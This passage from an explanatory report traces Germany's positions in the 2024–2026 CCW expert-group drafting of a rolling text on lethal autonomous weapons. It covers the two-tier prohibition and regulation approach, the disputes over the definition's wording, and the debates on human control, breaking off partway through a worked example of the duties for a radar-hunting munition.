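# Germany and the CCW rolling text on autonomous weapons, 2023–2026

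## The expert group, the rolling text and Germany's starting position

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator intervening. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, to discuss whether such weapons need their own international rules. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts, with Germany taking part, drafted elements of a possible new instrument under the convention. When the drafting began, the German government had committed in writing to work towards outlawing weapons wholly beyond human control. Halfway through, a new coalition took office, and its coalition agreement no longer contained that commitment.

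### The Convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. The Convention itself contains only general provisions. The prohibitions and restrictions are in its five annexed protocols, each of which covers a particular kind of weapon or its effects. Protocol IV, for instance, bans blinding lasers. A sixth protocol could cover autonomous weapons.

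The treaty has 128 member states, which it calls High Contracting Parties. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, chaired the drafting from 2024 to 2026. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN member states, he stressed that the parties include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single delegation can block a report, or a sentence in it, by objecting. This has happened to the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works on autonomous weapons. The parties set up the GGE in 2016, after three years of informal expert meetings, and in 2019 they endorsed a list of guiding principles it had drawn up, but the group's work then stalled. According to Digital Watch's overview of the group's history, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the GGE closed its 2020 round without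 a substantive report, and in 2021 delegations could not agree on how to record their discussions.

In den Bosch defended the consensus rule in the 2025 briefing. He argued that a slow consensus that included everyone was better than a quick result that few militarily significant states would support. The rule's drawback became clear at the end of the process, in September 2026, when Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a text three years in the making. The complaint appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the committee that prepared that conference. Under majority voting, the other delegations could have rejected those changes.

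### The 2023 mandate

The annual meeting of the parties in November 2023 gave the GGE its instructions for 2024 to 2026. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025), the record of a later annual meeting, reproduces them in full. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. "Elements" are building blocks for a later document. "Without prejudging its nature" leaves open whether that document would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else, so states that disagreed on this point could all accept the wording.

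The GGE's first three-year mandate gave it ten meeting days a year and required a report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, though the parties asked it to finish before the end of 2025 if it could. The mandate did not authorise the group to negotiate, and in den Bosch told UN members in 2025 that the calls for a binding treaty from the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross went beyond it.

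### How the drafting worked

The rolling text came after the mandate. The chair, in den Bosch, first put it forward at the second session of 2024, held from 26 to 30 August. States had set out their proposals at the first session in March. In June he informally consulted observers on what counts as LAWS and how existing law applies to them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons GGE Chair holds informal consultation with CCW observers* (2024). (Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation and follows the talks closely.) His draft drew together this material and the group's earlier work, and he called it his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like.

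From then on, delegations commented on the text at each session, one numbered part or "box" at a time. In den Bosch revised boxes during the session, collected more comments between sessions, and then issued a new version of the whole text. Four "Friends of the Chair", delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland, helped him sound out delegations and their capitals. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, he issued new drafts of Boxes I and II on 5 March 2025, during that month's session, followed by Box III on 6 March and a full updated text on 12 May. He revised Box I on 3 September and added further suggestions the next day.

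Informal consultations took place between sessions. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, describes one held online on 28 January 2026, at which in den Bosch took observers through his latest changes. States outside the CCW and campaign groups could give their views at such meetings but could not block anything. The delegations that could block a text had to clear each new wording with their governments. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, one of them asked in March 2026 for a first draft of the final report by early June, because preparing for the last session would take a good deal of work between its ministries.

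Four versions mark the main stages:

- **November 2024.** Reaching Critical Will lists a text of 26 November, and Digital Watch describes one dated 8 November. The earlier of the two already had provisions on most of the subjects that the later boxes cover.
- **12 May 2025.** In den Bosch issued this version after the March session and presented it in New York as a text of five boxes.
- **18 December 2025.** This text was the basis for the session of March 2026.
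- **5 June 2026.** This is the last version that UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists under the name "rolling text". On 7 July the draft final report followed, and from then on delegations worked on the elements as part of its conclusions.

The five boxes stayed in the same order from May to December 2025. The titles below come from in den Bosch's briefing, and the contents come from the December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

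| Box | Title | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| I | Working characterisation | Which systems count as LAWS, in place of a legal definition |
| II | Application of international humanitarian law (IHL) | General rules of the law of armed conflict: it governs every weapon whatever the technology, and it binds states and people, not machines |
| III | Prohibitions and regulations | Uses that are forbidden, conditions on all other use, and the human judgement and control required |
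| IV | Further measures | Steps before deployment and over the weapon's life: legal reviews, testing, training, and safeguards against bias in data and against people's tendency to trust a machine too readily |
| V | Responsibility and accountability | Human answerability for decisions, a responsible chain of command, and the investigation of incidents |

Box III contains the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. A reservation at the top of the December text applied to all five boxes: "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore reopen any paragraph on the last day, even one that nobody had contested for a year.

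### The camps

States have disagreed about the purpose of the GGE's work since the group began. Digital Watch lists four options under discussion in 2018: a binding treaty, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies, and no new legal measures. By 2026, states fell into three broad camps.

Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and many others want to negotiate now. Brazil and Austria asked in September 2026 for a new protocol to the CCW, and Austria's delegate warned that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text in September 2025. By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. Sixty-six of them are parties to the CCW,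 just over half the membership, but the consensus rule means that a majority is not enough to open negotiations.

Russia and the United States hold that existing law is enough and oppose a new binding instrument, Reuters (2026) reported during the March session. Russia accepts that people must control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control. Türkiye went furthest, stating for the record on the last day of the talks that the group's work should not even be a step towards a treaty.

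States in the middle want new rules but will not press for a treaty that the major military powers oppose. In a September 2026 statement, France said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but also offered to work on any mandate that everyone could accept. Singapore's delegate explained such caution by saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and operating these weapons stayed out.

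Germany belongs in this middle group, on the side nearer the treaty camp. It co-wrote a paper on the need for human control with states including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand, according to SWP (2021), a foreign policy institute in Berlin. In 2025 Germany joined ten other European states in a working paper on the "human element", the role people must keep in decisions to use force. It was not among the eleven states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, that submitted draft articles based on existing humanitarian law that year. Germany has been less definite about legal form. Its delegate told the preparatory committee in September 2026, according to the automatic transcript, that Germany looked forward to discussing the next mandate and to further work on "a meaningful instrument". The delegate did not call for a binding treaty or for negotiations in that statement.

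### Germany's position in 2023 and the coalition agreements

The Federal Foreign Office represents Germany in Geneva through its disarmament ambassador and the ambassador's staff. Their political instructions start from the coalition agreement, the programme that German governing parties negotiate before they take office. Ministries treat the agreement as a list of government promises, although it is not law.

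The coalition agreement in force in November 2023 was the *Koalitionsvertrag 2021–2025* (2021) between the SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen and the FDP, under which the Greens ran the Foreign Office. In it, the three parties rejected lethal autonomous weapons "die vollständig der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen sind" (that are removed entirely from human authority) and promised to actively pursue their "internationale Ächtung" (international outlawing). Elsewhere in it, they promised early arms control initiatives on military AI and agreed to let the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, arm its drones.

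The words "vollständig" (entirely) and "Ächtung" limit this commitment. "Vollständig" confines the rejection to weapons over which people have no authority left, so it does not cover a weapon that selects its own targets within limits a commander has set. The formula that SWP quoted earlier in 2021 did not contain the word. "Ächtung" can mean either a legal ban or public condemnation, and SWP pointed out that the German demand, as worded, need not amount to a legally binding prohibition. Germany thus entered the drafting with a clear aim for the most extreme weapons and was free to decide its position on almost everything else, including whether to seek a treaty or a declaration.

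The coalition broke up in November 2024. The next coalition's programme, the *Koalitionsvertrag* (2025) of the CDU, CSU and SPD, has no sentence on autonomous weapons in its chapter on foreign and defence policy. It has only a general sentence in which the parties describe their commitment to arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament as a long-term goal. A few pages later they promise to promote artificial intelligence and unmanned systems for the Bundeswehr, "auch kampffähige" (including ones capable of combat).

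In March 2025 the coalition negotiators' working group on foreign affairs and defence produced a draft that still included the older aim. CDU, CSU and SPD's *Arbeitsgruppe 12 (Verteidigung, Außen, Entwicklung, Menschenrechte)* (2025) named as a goal "die weltweite Ächtung vollautonomer Systeme", the worldwide outlawing of fully autonomous systems acting wholly outside human control. The passage was in square brackets, which the draft uses for wording not yet settled, and the final chapter left it out. The draft does not show which party objected, if any did, or whether the sentence was just cut for length. Its absence was not a reversal, since the new coalition did not endorse such weapons. But from the spring of 2025 German diplomats could no longer cite a sentence in the government's programme that obliged it to seek their outlawing.

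### The adoption of the report

The GGE held its sixth and last session under the mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. A revised draft of the final report went out on Thursday. Delegations had still not finished by Friday afternoon, and Türkiye read out the statement it had prepared for the adoption because it would not be able to do so later. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch then proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue without formally passing its deadline, and called the parties back for 7:30 that evening.

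That evening the group adopted the report by consensus. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the next day that 128 states had agreed, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. That figure is the CCW's entire membership, but the rule required only that no party in the room object.

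## Which weapons Germany wanted prohibited and which regulated

Within the two-tier approach, Germany wanted to ban weapons that operate wholly outside human control and to regulate all other weapons with autonomous functions. Drawing the line between the two was difficult, and in March 2025 the German delegation described it in two ways that were not entirely consistent.

### The two tiers in the 2022 paper

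Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden set out the approach in their *Working paper* (2022). They started from what they saw as wide agreement in the GGE that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that states should not develop or use a weapon that cannot comply with it.

The banned tier would cover fully autonomous lethal weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". This chain is the line of people, from commander to operator, who answer for an attack. States would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use these weapons.

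The regulated tier would cover all "other lethal weapons systems featuring autonomy". States could develop and use these only if they complied with international law, kept appropriate human control, preserved human responsibility and took measures against the risks. The seven states wanted to balance humanitarian concerns with access to technology that also has civilian uses, so they did not want to ban this larger group.

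The seven states argued that existing law already implies the ban. Weapons that cannot be used lawfully are "de facto prohibited", they wrote, and weapons completely outside human control are "therefore" unlawful. They did not explain how the second claim follows from the first, but they wrote elsewhere that people must judge whether an attack distinguishes civilians from fighters, whether the expected harm is proportionate and what precautions to take, and that responsibility for those judgements can never pass to a machine. If nobody controls the weapon, nobody carries out these duties. The ban would have added little to the law as they understood it, beyond an agreed statement that the absence of human control is enough to make a weapon unlawful.

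### Germany's own definition

Germany narrowed the class of weapons it wanted prohibited in its 23 May 2024 reply to the UN Secretary-General, published in the United Nations' collection of states' views, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It defined LAWS as weapons that meet all of the following conditions. Once activated, the weapon can identify, select, track and apply force to targets. It acts outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and it does not allow further human intervention. It can also set its own objectives, or change its programme or mission, with no possibility of human validation.

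Germany considered fully autonomous weapons incompatible with international law and proposed a legally binding ban on them, along with regulations for "weapons systems with autonomous functions". Germany's *Working Paper*, submitted in November 2024, kept the same division, with "an effective prohibition of fully autonomous weapons systems" and regulation of weapons with autonomous functions.

Germany used "LAWS" only for the weapons it wanted prohibited. France used the term more broadly, proposing in its own reply to the Secretary-General a definition that would cover both weapons completely outside human control and weapons with "autonomy in high-level functions". The rolling text also used the broad sense, prohibiting some LAWS and setting conditions for the use of the others.

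In its reply, Germany also excluded air-defence systems such as Patriot from the discussion. Once someone has activated them, these systems can detect, select and engage incoming missiles without human intervention. Germany called them "automatic" rather than autonomous because their algorithms are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same response, whereas the algorithms of autonomous systems work with probabilities. According to the Secretary-General's summary, several states held similar views and noted that armies had used such systems for decades without legal controversy.

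This test has awkward results. A munition that compares radar signals with a fixed list and dives at the first match could also count as deterministic, although it searches for targets far from the people who launched it. An air-defence system could come to count as autonomous if a software update added a probabilistic classifier, even if its crew used it exactly as before.

### The proposal to insert "further"

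In March 2025, the GGE was using a working characterisation of LAWS that it had provisionally agreed in November 2024. This characterisation defined a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technology able to "identify and/or select, and engage a target", and to do so "without intervention by a human user" (reproduced in Congressional Research Service, 2025).

On 3 March Germany generally supported this wording but asked to add "further", so that it would read "without further intervention by a human user". The United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, records the German delegate's argument that without the addition the characterisation would apply only to fully autonomous weapons, "rendering the two-stage approach meaningless".

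The argument depends on a strict reading of "without intervention". Somebody activates almost every weapon and tells it what to look for. If that counts as intervention, the characterisation covers only weapons that no person has directed at all. Those would all belong in the banned tier, leaving none to regulate. The word "further" avoids this because it implies that people have already played some part. A weapon that finds its own targets after a soldier programmes and launches it would count as a LAWS and could be regulated.

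In the same statement, however, the delegate defined a LAWS as a weapon "completely removed from human control" and not subject to any responsible chain of command, which describes the banned tier. If every LAWS fits that definition, the regulated tier is empty whether or not the text contains the word "further".

The two statements are consistent only if "LAWS" means different things in them. In the argument for "further", it covers both tiers, as in the rolling text, while in the definition it covers only the banned tier, as in Germany's 2024 usage. On this reading, Germany wanted a broad characterisation and a narrow ban within it, which matches the 2022 paper. But the delegate presented the definition as an explanation of the amendment, so a listener could fairly have concluded that Germany wanted the whole instrument to cover only weapons beyond all control.

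The definition has a second problem. The delegate also described a LAWS as a weapon that "does not allow further intervention" after activation, but a weapon can operate without intervention and still allow it, as an air-defence system does when its crew can switch it off. A weapon that allows no intervention can also be within a chain of command, because a commander may have chosen the area, time and type of target before launch. The 2022 paper allowed such weapons in the regulated tier, since it required that people be able to deactivate a weapon if necessary, "unless technically not feasible". Germany's earlier view therefore cannot have been that a weapon belonged in the banned tier just because no one could intervene after activation.

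Other participants saw no need for the amendment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the same meeting that the characterisation should be broad and that the later provisions would separate prohibited weapons from restricted ones. It read the existing wording as covering any weapon for which no human selects the specific target, even if people have chosen the type of target.

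The December 2025 text did not include the word Germany wanted, but it achieved much of that word's purpose. It kept the phrase "without intervention", now by a human "operator", and the sentence below says that a weapon remains a LAWS even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. This rules out the strict reading that had worried the German delegation.

### A ban on weapons that no army wants?

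A narrow ban can be criticized for covering only weapons that militaries don't want, since a weapon that sets its own objectives and operates outside human command endangers the army that launches it. States could accept such a ban without giving up anything they own or intend to buy, and then present it as a ban on autonomous killing. Germany's 2024 definition is especially open to this criticism because a weapon would have to meet all of its conditions to be banned.

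One argument for banning these weapons early is that armies could reach this point gradually, through steps that may each look reasonable. Rohrbach (2026) points out in *Maschine am Abzug*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that shortening the time between choosing a target and attacking it is an explicit aim of military automation. An early ban would set a limit while states would still give up little by accepting it.

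The ban was only half of the proposal. Under the 2022 paper, states could develop or use weapons in the regulated tier only if they met the conditions. A weapon that failed them would also be off limits, even if it fell well short of full autonomy. Most of the limits would then come from the conditions, and the narrowness of the ban would matter less, but only if the conditions bound states. In its 2024 reply, Germany expressly asked for a legally binding instrument for the ban but wrote only of "a set of regulations" for everything else. If those regulations were voluntary, the objection that the ban was too narrow would stand.

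### Paragraph 25: "can" and "lethal force"

By the last session, in August and September 2026, the characterisation had become paragraph 25 of the draft report. A 2026 version covered weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without the operator intervening (quoted in Sari 2026). On 31 August, in den Bosch proposed that the weapon and its components "operate together to" perform these functions, and that they engage the target "with lethal force".

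Germany's ambassador responded the next morning, promising "utmost flexibility", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He supported a British proposal to keep "can". The choice between "can" and "to" affects which weapons the paragraph covers, because "can" refers to what a weapon is able to do, while "to" may be read as referring to what it is for. If "to" is read that way, a state could argue that a weapon able to choose its own targets is not a LAWS because its makers designed it mainly for something else. Israel preferred "to" because it thought the word tied the components more clearly to the functions that define the system.

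Germany was willing to compromise on adding "with lethal force". The ambassador noted that "lethal" was already part of the name LAWS, but said the addition could work if paragraph 25(b) stayed as it was. In the December 2025 version, that paragraph kept a LAWS within the characterisation even if it could be used merely to injure people or damage objects.

Belgium thought the added words would create a new condition and could exclude cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons. Norway and Canada preferred "force" alone. Japan thought 25(b) solved the problem. It does for a weapon that can kill but is aimed at an empty radar station, but it does not clearly help with Belgium's examples, which may have no lethal capability. Germany's condition therefore protected most, but not all, of the paragraph's scope. In March 2025 the German delegation had still been considering an ICRC proposal to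 define "lethal" as expressly including injury and damage to objects.

States also disagreed over when a human choice takes a weapon out of the characterisation. Under in den Bosch's proposal, a weapon fell outside it only if people determined both the specific target and the moment of engagement. Israel objected that whoever picks the target has already made the decisive judgement. China pointed out that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War and that their users cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. Germany was still studying the point but agreed with the United Kingdom that "circumstances" might fit better than "moment".

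Before the report was adopted on 4 September, in den Bosch read out the understandings on which the group had worked, as recorded in an automatic United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" applied to the whole characterisation. A system's design purpose and primary function did not matter, and the group had rejected proposals to take them into account. This gave Germany the substance of what it had wanted from "can". It also meant that a weapon was not exempt merely because it was defensive.

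He then explained that the exclusion for a "specific group of targets" applies to a group that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, but not to a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects.

### Four weapons under the three wordings

Four examples show what these differences amount to. The second column follows Germany's strict reading of the November 2024 text.

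| Weapon | "Without intervention" | "Without further intervention" | Paragraph 25 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at one chosen ship | Not a LAWS: a person chose the ship | Arguable: nobody intervenes after launch | Not a LAWS: people determined the specific target |
| Air-defence gun that an operator can stop | Not a LAWS: a person activates and supervises it | LAWS when it fires without further input | LAWS: it is capable of choosing and engaging targets itself |
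| Munition sent to strike any radar in an area | Not a LAWS: a person set the area and type of target | LAWS | LAWS: "any radar" is a class of targets |
| System that nobody can recall | LAWS only if nobody directed it beforehand | LAWS if it chooses its own targets | LAWS if it chooses its own targets |

Israel warned in March 2025 that even the existing wording might cover homing missiles, which identify a signal on their way to a target that a human has picked. The word "further" in Germany's amendment would have increased this risk, because it discounts what people did before launch. The ICRC's reading avoids the problem because "identify" means drawing up a general target profile, "select" means matching a particular object to it, and only a weapon that selects is a LAWS. Paragraph 25 achieves the same result directly.

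Germany's own position and the 2026 text are furthest apart on the air-defence gun. Germany would have classed a gun with deterministic algorithms as automatic, not as a LAWS. Under the chair's understanding, the gun is a LAWS because it can operate without intervention, even if an operator stands ready to stop it. The rules for LAWS therefore apply to its use, but this classification does not make it illegal. The December 2025 text left open whether certain types of system would be excluded later, so Germany could still seek an exemption.

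The radar-hunting munition is the typical weapon of the regulated tier. People decide that it should attack radars, and where, but the munition selects which radar to hit. Norway's delegate said on 1 September that a weapon falls outside the characterisation of LAWS if an operator picks out a specific group, such as a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. A weapon sent against anything that is an enemy vehicle remains a LAWS, because being an enemy vehicle is only a trait.

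Systems that nobody can recall show the weakness in Germany's definition of March 2025. Many homing missiles cannot be recalled either, so this feature alone does not distinguish dangerous weapons from ordinary ones. Under paragraph 25, the test is who chose the target. Germany's ban would apply only if the system were also outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

On Germany's reading, the word "further" affects whether the definition covers the gun and the radar-hunting munition, the kinds of weapon a regulated tier is meant to cover. Paragraph 25 covers both without casting doubt on the status of the homing missile.

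### What became of the prohibitions

The characterisation decides only which weapons the rules apply to. The prohibitions were in Box III, where Germany's formula had less success. According to Digital Watch, the text of 8 November 2024 still prohibited LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, which was close to the ban Germany wanted.

The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS had no such clause. It prohibited the use of LAWS in three situations:

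- The weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or is "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL".
- Its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires.
- The attack is aimed at civilians or civilian objects.

Under another paragraph, states were not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. The text now required human judgement and control in the use of LAWS, but no longer prohibited weapons that lack it as a separate class. It kept the 2022 paper's premise that weapons unable to comply with the law are prohibited, but not its conclusion that weapons outside human control are therefore prohibited. Governments that share Germany's view can still draw that conclusion from the words "otherwise incapable", but others are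 free to disagree.

On 3 September 2026, the day before the report was adopted, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer and left the subject to possible future negotiations. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the automatic transcript for that day, he told delegates that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while the softer "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Switzerland found the revised draft less ambitious than it had hoped but thought, on a first reading, that it preserved the logic of the two tiers.

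The deletion removed something Germany had sought, since both the 2022 paper and Germany's 2024 reply called for a ban starting at the development stage. Rohrbach mainly blames US and Russian delegates for the cuts made in the final round, which also removed a reference to ethical standards.

The adopted report still contained prohibitions, as in den Bosch later told the committee preparing the Review Conference. Türkiye, however, stated for the record that it understood the word "must" in several paragraphs, including 31 and 32, as reflecting only existing obligations. Those two paragraphs had been among the prohibitions in the July draft, so on Türkiye's reading they prohibit nothing new.

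### Two other ways to draw the line

This outcome is closer to the draft articles that the United States, the United Kingdom and nine other states submitted in 2025 without Germany. Those articles were based on existing humanitarian law, under which the test is whether a weapon can be used lawfully. Germany also relied on that law but wanted to name a class of weapons that can never be used lawfully.

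The ICRC wanted to go beyond existing law. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), it proposed a ban on developing and using LAWS that are triggered by people or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

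A second proposal would have limited LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These are far less likely to change status than a bus carrying soldiers, which may be a lawful target but become a civilian vehicle again before the weapon strikes. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained such a limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

The ICRC's proposed ban depends on what a weapon targets, while Germany's depends on human control. The ICRC proposal would therefore ban a sentry gun that fires at people by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, whereas the German proposal would regulate it. Germany's 2022, 2024 and March 2025 definitions of prohibited weapons contain no separate rule for weapons that target people.

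## What Germany meant by human control, and the duties that follow

Germany was willing to permit most autonomous weapons under conditions because it believed people could keep control of a weapon that picks its own targets. In its November 2024 working paper, Germany called it "paramount" that armies develop, deploy and use any weapons system only "within a framework of human control". It added that states broadly agreed on the substance of the human role, "whatever language countries choose" to describe it.

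By September 2026 hardly any delegation was asking for a person to steer or watch a weapon at every moment, so Germany was right on this point. But it was too optimistic overall, because states still disagreed about whether control itself has to be human, how long a decision made before launch remains valid, and whether the safeguards are compulsory.

### The framework of human control

In a submission on military AI to the UN Secretary-General dated 11 April 2025, Germany (2025) described a framework of human control as a set of "technologically possible steps and actions" that fix clear boundaries for the system's algorithm. It considered international law, particularly IHL, central to those boundaries. Germany also said that control includes "an element of judgment" and that no weapon can comply with IHL without an effective framework of human control.

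Under this definition, people control a weapon largely by deciding in advance what it will be able to do. An officer who confines a munition to one valley and one kind of target may have controlled it even if nobody can reach it after launch. The phrase "technologically possible" is a weak point because a government could use it to excuse leaving out a safeguard that engineers cannot build. But if lawful use depends on an effective framework, an army could not lawfully use a weapon that engineers cannot confine well enough, though Germany did not spell this out.

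In the same submission, Germany insisted that technological progress must not suffer and described AI as an integral part of major defence projects. A framework of limits allows such projects, but requiring constant supervision would rule out many of them.

Germany also listed political commitments it had already made. In February 2025 it endorsed the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI enabled Weapon Systems. It remained committed to NATO's 2021 Principles of Responsible Use, which call for human responsibility, measures against bias, and AI that is explainable, traceable and reliable.

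### The human-element paper and its sponsors

Germany co-sponsored the 2025 GGE working paper on the "human element" with Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden, according to Reaching Critical Will.

Delegations were then debating whether control has to be direct. In den Bosch asked them about this in March 2025 and again in May, as Human Rights Watch (2025) recalled during an online consultation. He also wrote a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the rolling text's phrase for a human role that varies with the weapon and the situation.

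Several sponsors of the human-element paper answered the question on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of that morning's meeting. France said that a commander must be able to anticipate a weapon's effects, direct them at a specific military objective and limit incidental harm. It added that the control required varies from case to case, may be direct or indirect, and can begin during the weapon's development. Sweden agreed that control can be indirect, including through technical systems.

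The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), an article on European positions, describes the German view in similar terms, as "control in design" and "control in use". Control in design covers what makers build into a weapon, such as a timer that ends the mission. Control in use covers what the commander decides for a particular attack.

Judgement and control mean different things in this debate. Egypt's delegate explained that people use judgement to determine whether an attack complies with IHL, and control to put that determination into effect. With control but no judgement, a machine could stay within its limits even though nobody has asked whether those limits are lawful.

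### Two rival views

Campaign groups and many states have long called for "meaningful human control". Sweden recalled that many governments already saw "context-appropriate" control as a compromise. Stop Killer Robots told the September meeting that the same sufficient level of control should always be required, and that only the measures for achieving it should vary. Germany, according to the Lieber Institute, holds that the required level depends on the context and the weapon's capabilities. The two positions may be close in practice, since Stop Killer Robots accepted that control need not be constant or direct, and Germany does not let context override IHL. But the campaign's version makes it harder for an army to argue that less control was enough because it was in a hurry.

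Other states think that human control adds no standard to existing law. Czechia's delegate said that the decisive question is whether an army can use a system in compliance with IHL in the expected circumstances, and that control is a means to that end. The United States said that control and human judgement are components of compliance but not legal rules. Yet Czechia also insisted that people, and never another autonomous system, must make the legal assessment, which brings it close to Germany on what armies should do. The remaining difference is mostly about what a critic must prove. If a framework of control is a necessary condition, the critic needs to show only that it was missing. On the Czech view, the critic must show that the weapon could not comply with another rule, such as distinction.

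Germany's position most resembles that of the ICRC. According to the UN's automatic transcript of the afternoon meeting, the ICRC's delegate argued that existing IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

### Where the agreement on substance ended

Varella (2026) reports in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that, at the March 2026 session, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations thought this too weak. In den Bosch later tried to find a compromise by changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer came before "control".

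States disagreed about substance as well as word order. The United States argued that weapons have contained automated measures of control for decades. The United Kingdom described human mechanisms as only one part of the controls that lawful use may need. Portugal feared that the new word order would allow control without any human involvement, and Peru rejected any wording under which the system could control itself. Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase could lead readers to expect continuous human control.

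Germany preferred the old order of the paragraphs but said their content mattered more. It also conceded that the existing compromise "does not work for all delegations", which was more sober than its remark in 2024. This flexibility made sense because Germany's own definition counts technical boundaries as control as long as people set them.

Germany took a clearer position on an Irish proposal. Ireland worried that a decision made before activation could replace human judgement indefinitely, even as it fit the situation less and less. Its draft therefore required people to keep both the judgement needed to assess compliance and the capacity to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Germany preferred this sentence to the chair's version but wanted to cut the quoted words because readers might take them to require constant control or oversight, which IHL does not.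 Singapore shared this concern and gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

Cutting the last words would have met Singapore's objection but undermined Ireland's purpose. A government could then argue that limits set before launch give effect to human judgement, however long the weapon operates afterwards. Austria said it could not accept wording that made a single prior authorisation sufficient.

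### The duties applied to one munition

Suppose a commander sends a munition to destroy air-defence radars before an air raid. It circles over an area of 20 by 30 kilometres for up to an hour, compares radar signals with a stored list and dives at the first match. Such a munition belongs in the regulated tier. The December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS sets out the following duties, most of them worded with "should".

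Someone in a responsible chain of command must assess the legal effects of letting the munition identify, select and engage targets, with due regard for ethical considerations. The commander needs to know whether an airport in the area uses a radar similar to the target's, and who lives or works near the likely targets. Even if the software classifies the signal, a person must decide whether attacking that class of object would be lawful.

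The commander must limit the mission's targets, area, duration and scale enough to anticipate and control its effects. The text sets no maximum area or duration. An hour-long mission may be acceptable over an abandoned front line but too long beside an airport that is about to reopen. The December text also required a defined perimeter and restricted LAWS to "military objects". The latter restriction adds little here because air-defence radars are military by nature.

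It also included a limit on the number of engagements. In den Bosch proposed deleting this limit in August 2026, and Germany agreed, arguing that it might not suit every case and that restricting the scale of the operation would cover the same concern. Italy and Spain, both sponsors of the human-element paper, also supported the deletion. Czechia pointed out that a system defending against many incoming threats may have to fire many times in a very short period.

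Ireland and Egypt wanted to keep the number of strikes in the text because it was one of the few concrete limits there. The number makes no difference for one munition that destroys itself on impact. But if the commander sends fifty, or a drone that can reload, somebody has to decide how many strikes the legal assessment covers. "Scale" can include that number, as Germany said, but the number is easier to leave out of the assessment if the text does not mention it.

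The munition must not significantly change its mission parameters, through machine learning or otherwise, without human intervention. If it finds no radar, for example, it must not widen its search area or add a new type of signal to its list on its own.

Germany said that a person should carry out or authorise any substantial change to a weapon's target or mission parameters, whenever it occurs. A later draft had applied this rule only "while active in an operational context", and Germany supported in den Bosch's proposal to delete those words. Türkiye wanted to restore them, because a weapon under electronic attack may have to adapt when its crew cannot reach it. As an alternative, it proposed that a person could authorise the later use of the modified system instead. India asked what separates a substantial change from a minor one, a question that also applies to Germany's position.

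People must be able to deactivate the munition in time, "and/or" it must have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it. A commander who cannot recall the munition can comply by choosing a model that destroys itself when the hour is up. Such a model fits the German idea of control through boundaries, but it would not protect a civilian aircraft that switches on a similar radar after ten minutes.

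**Legal review and testing.** Long before the mission, the state should review whether international law would prohibit the munition in some or all circumstances. It should repeat the review after any modification that significantly affects how the munition finds and attacks targets, such as a new signal list. It should also test the weapon, including in realistic simulations. The commander then has to check that the planned mission resembles the test conditions, because results from open desert may not predict how the munition will perform in a city full of reflected signals.

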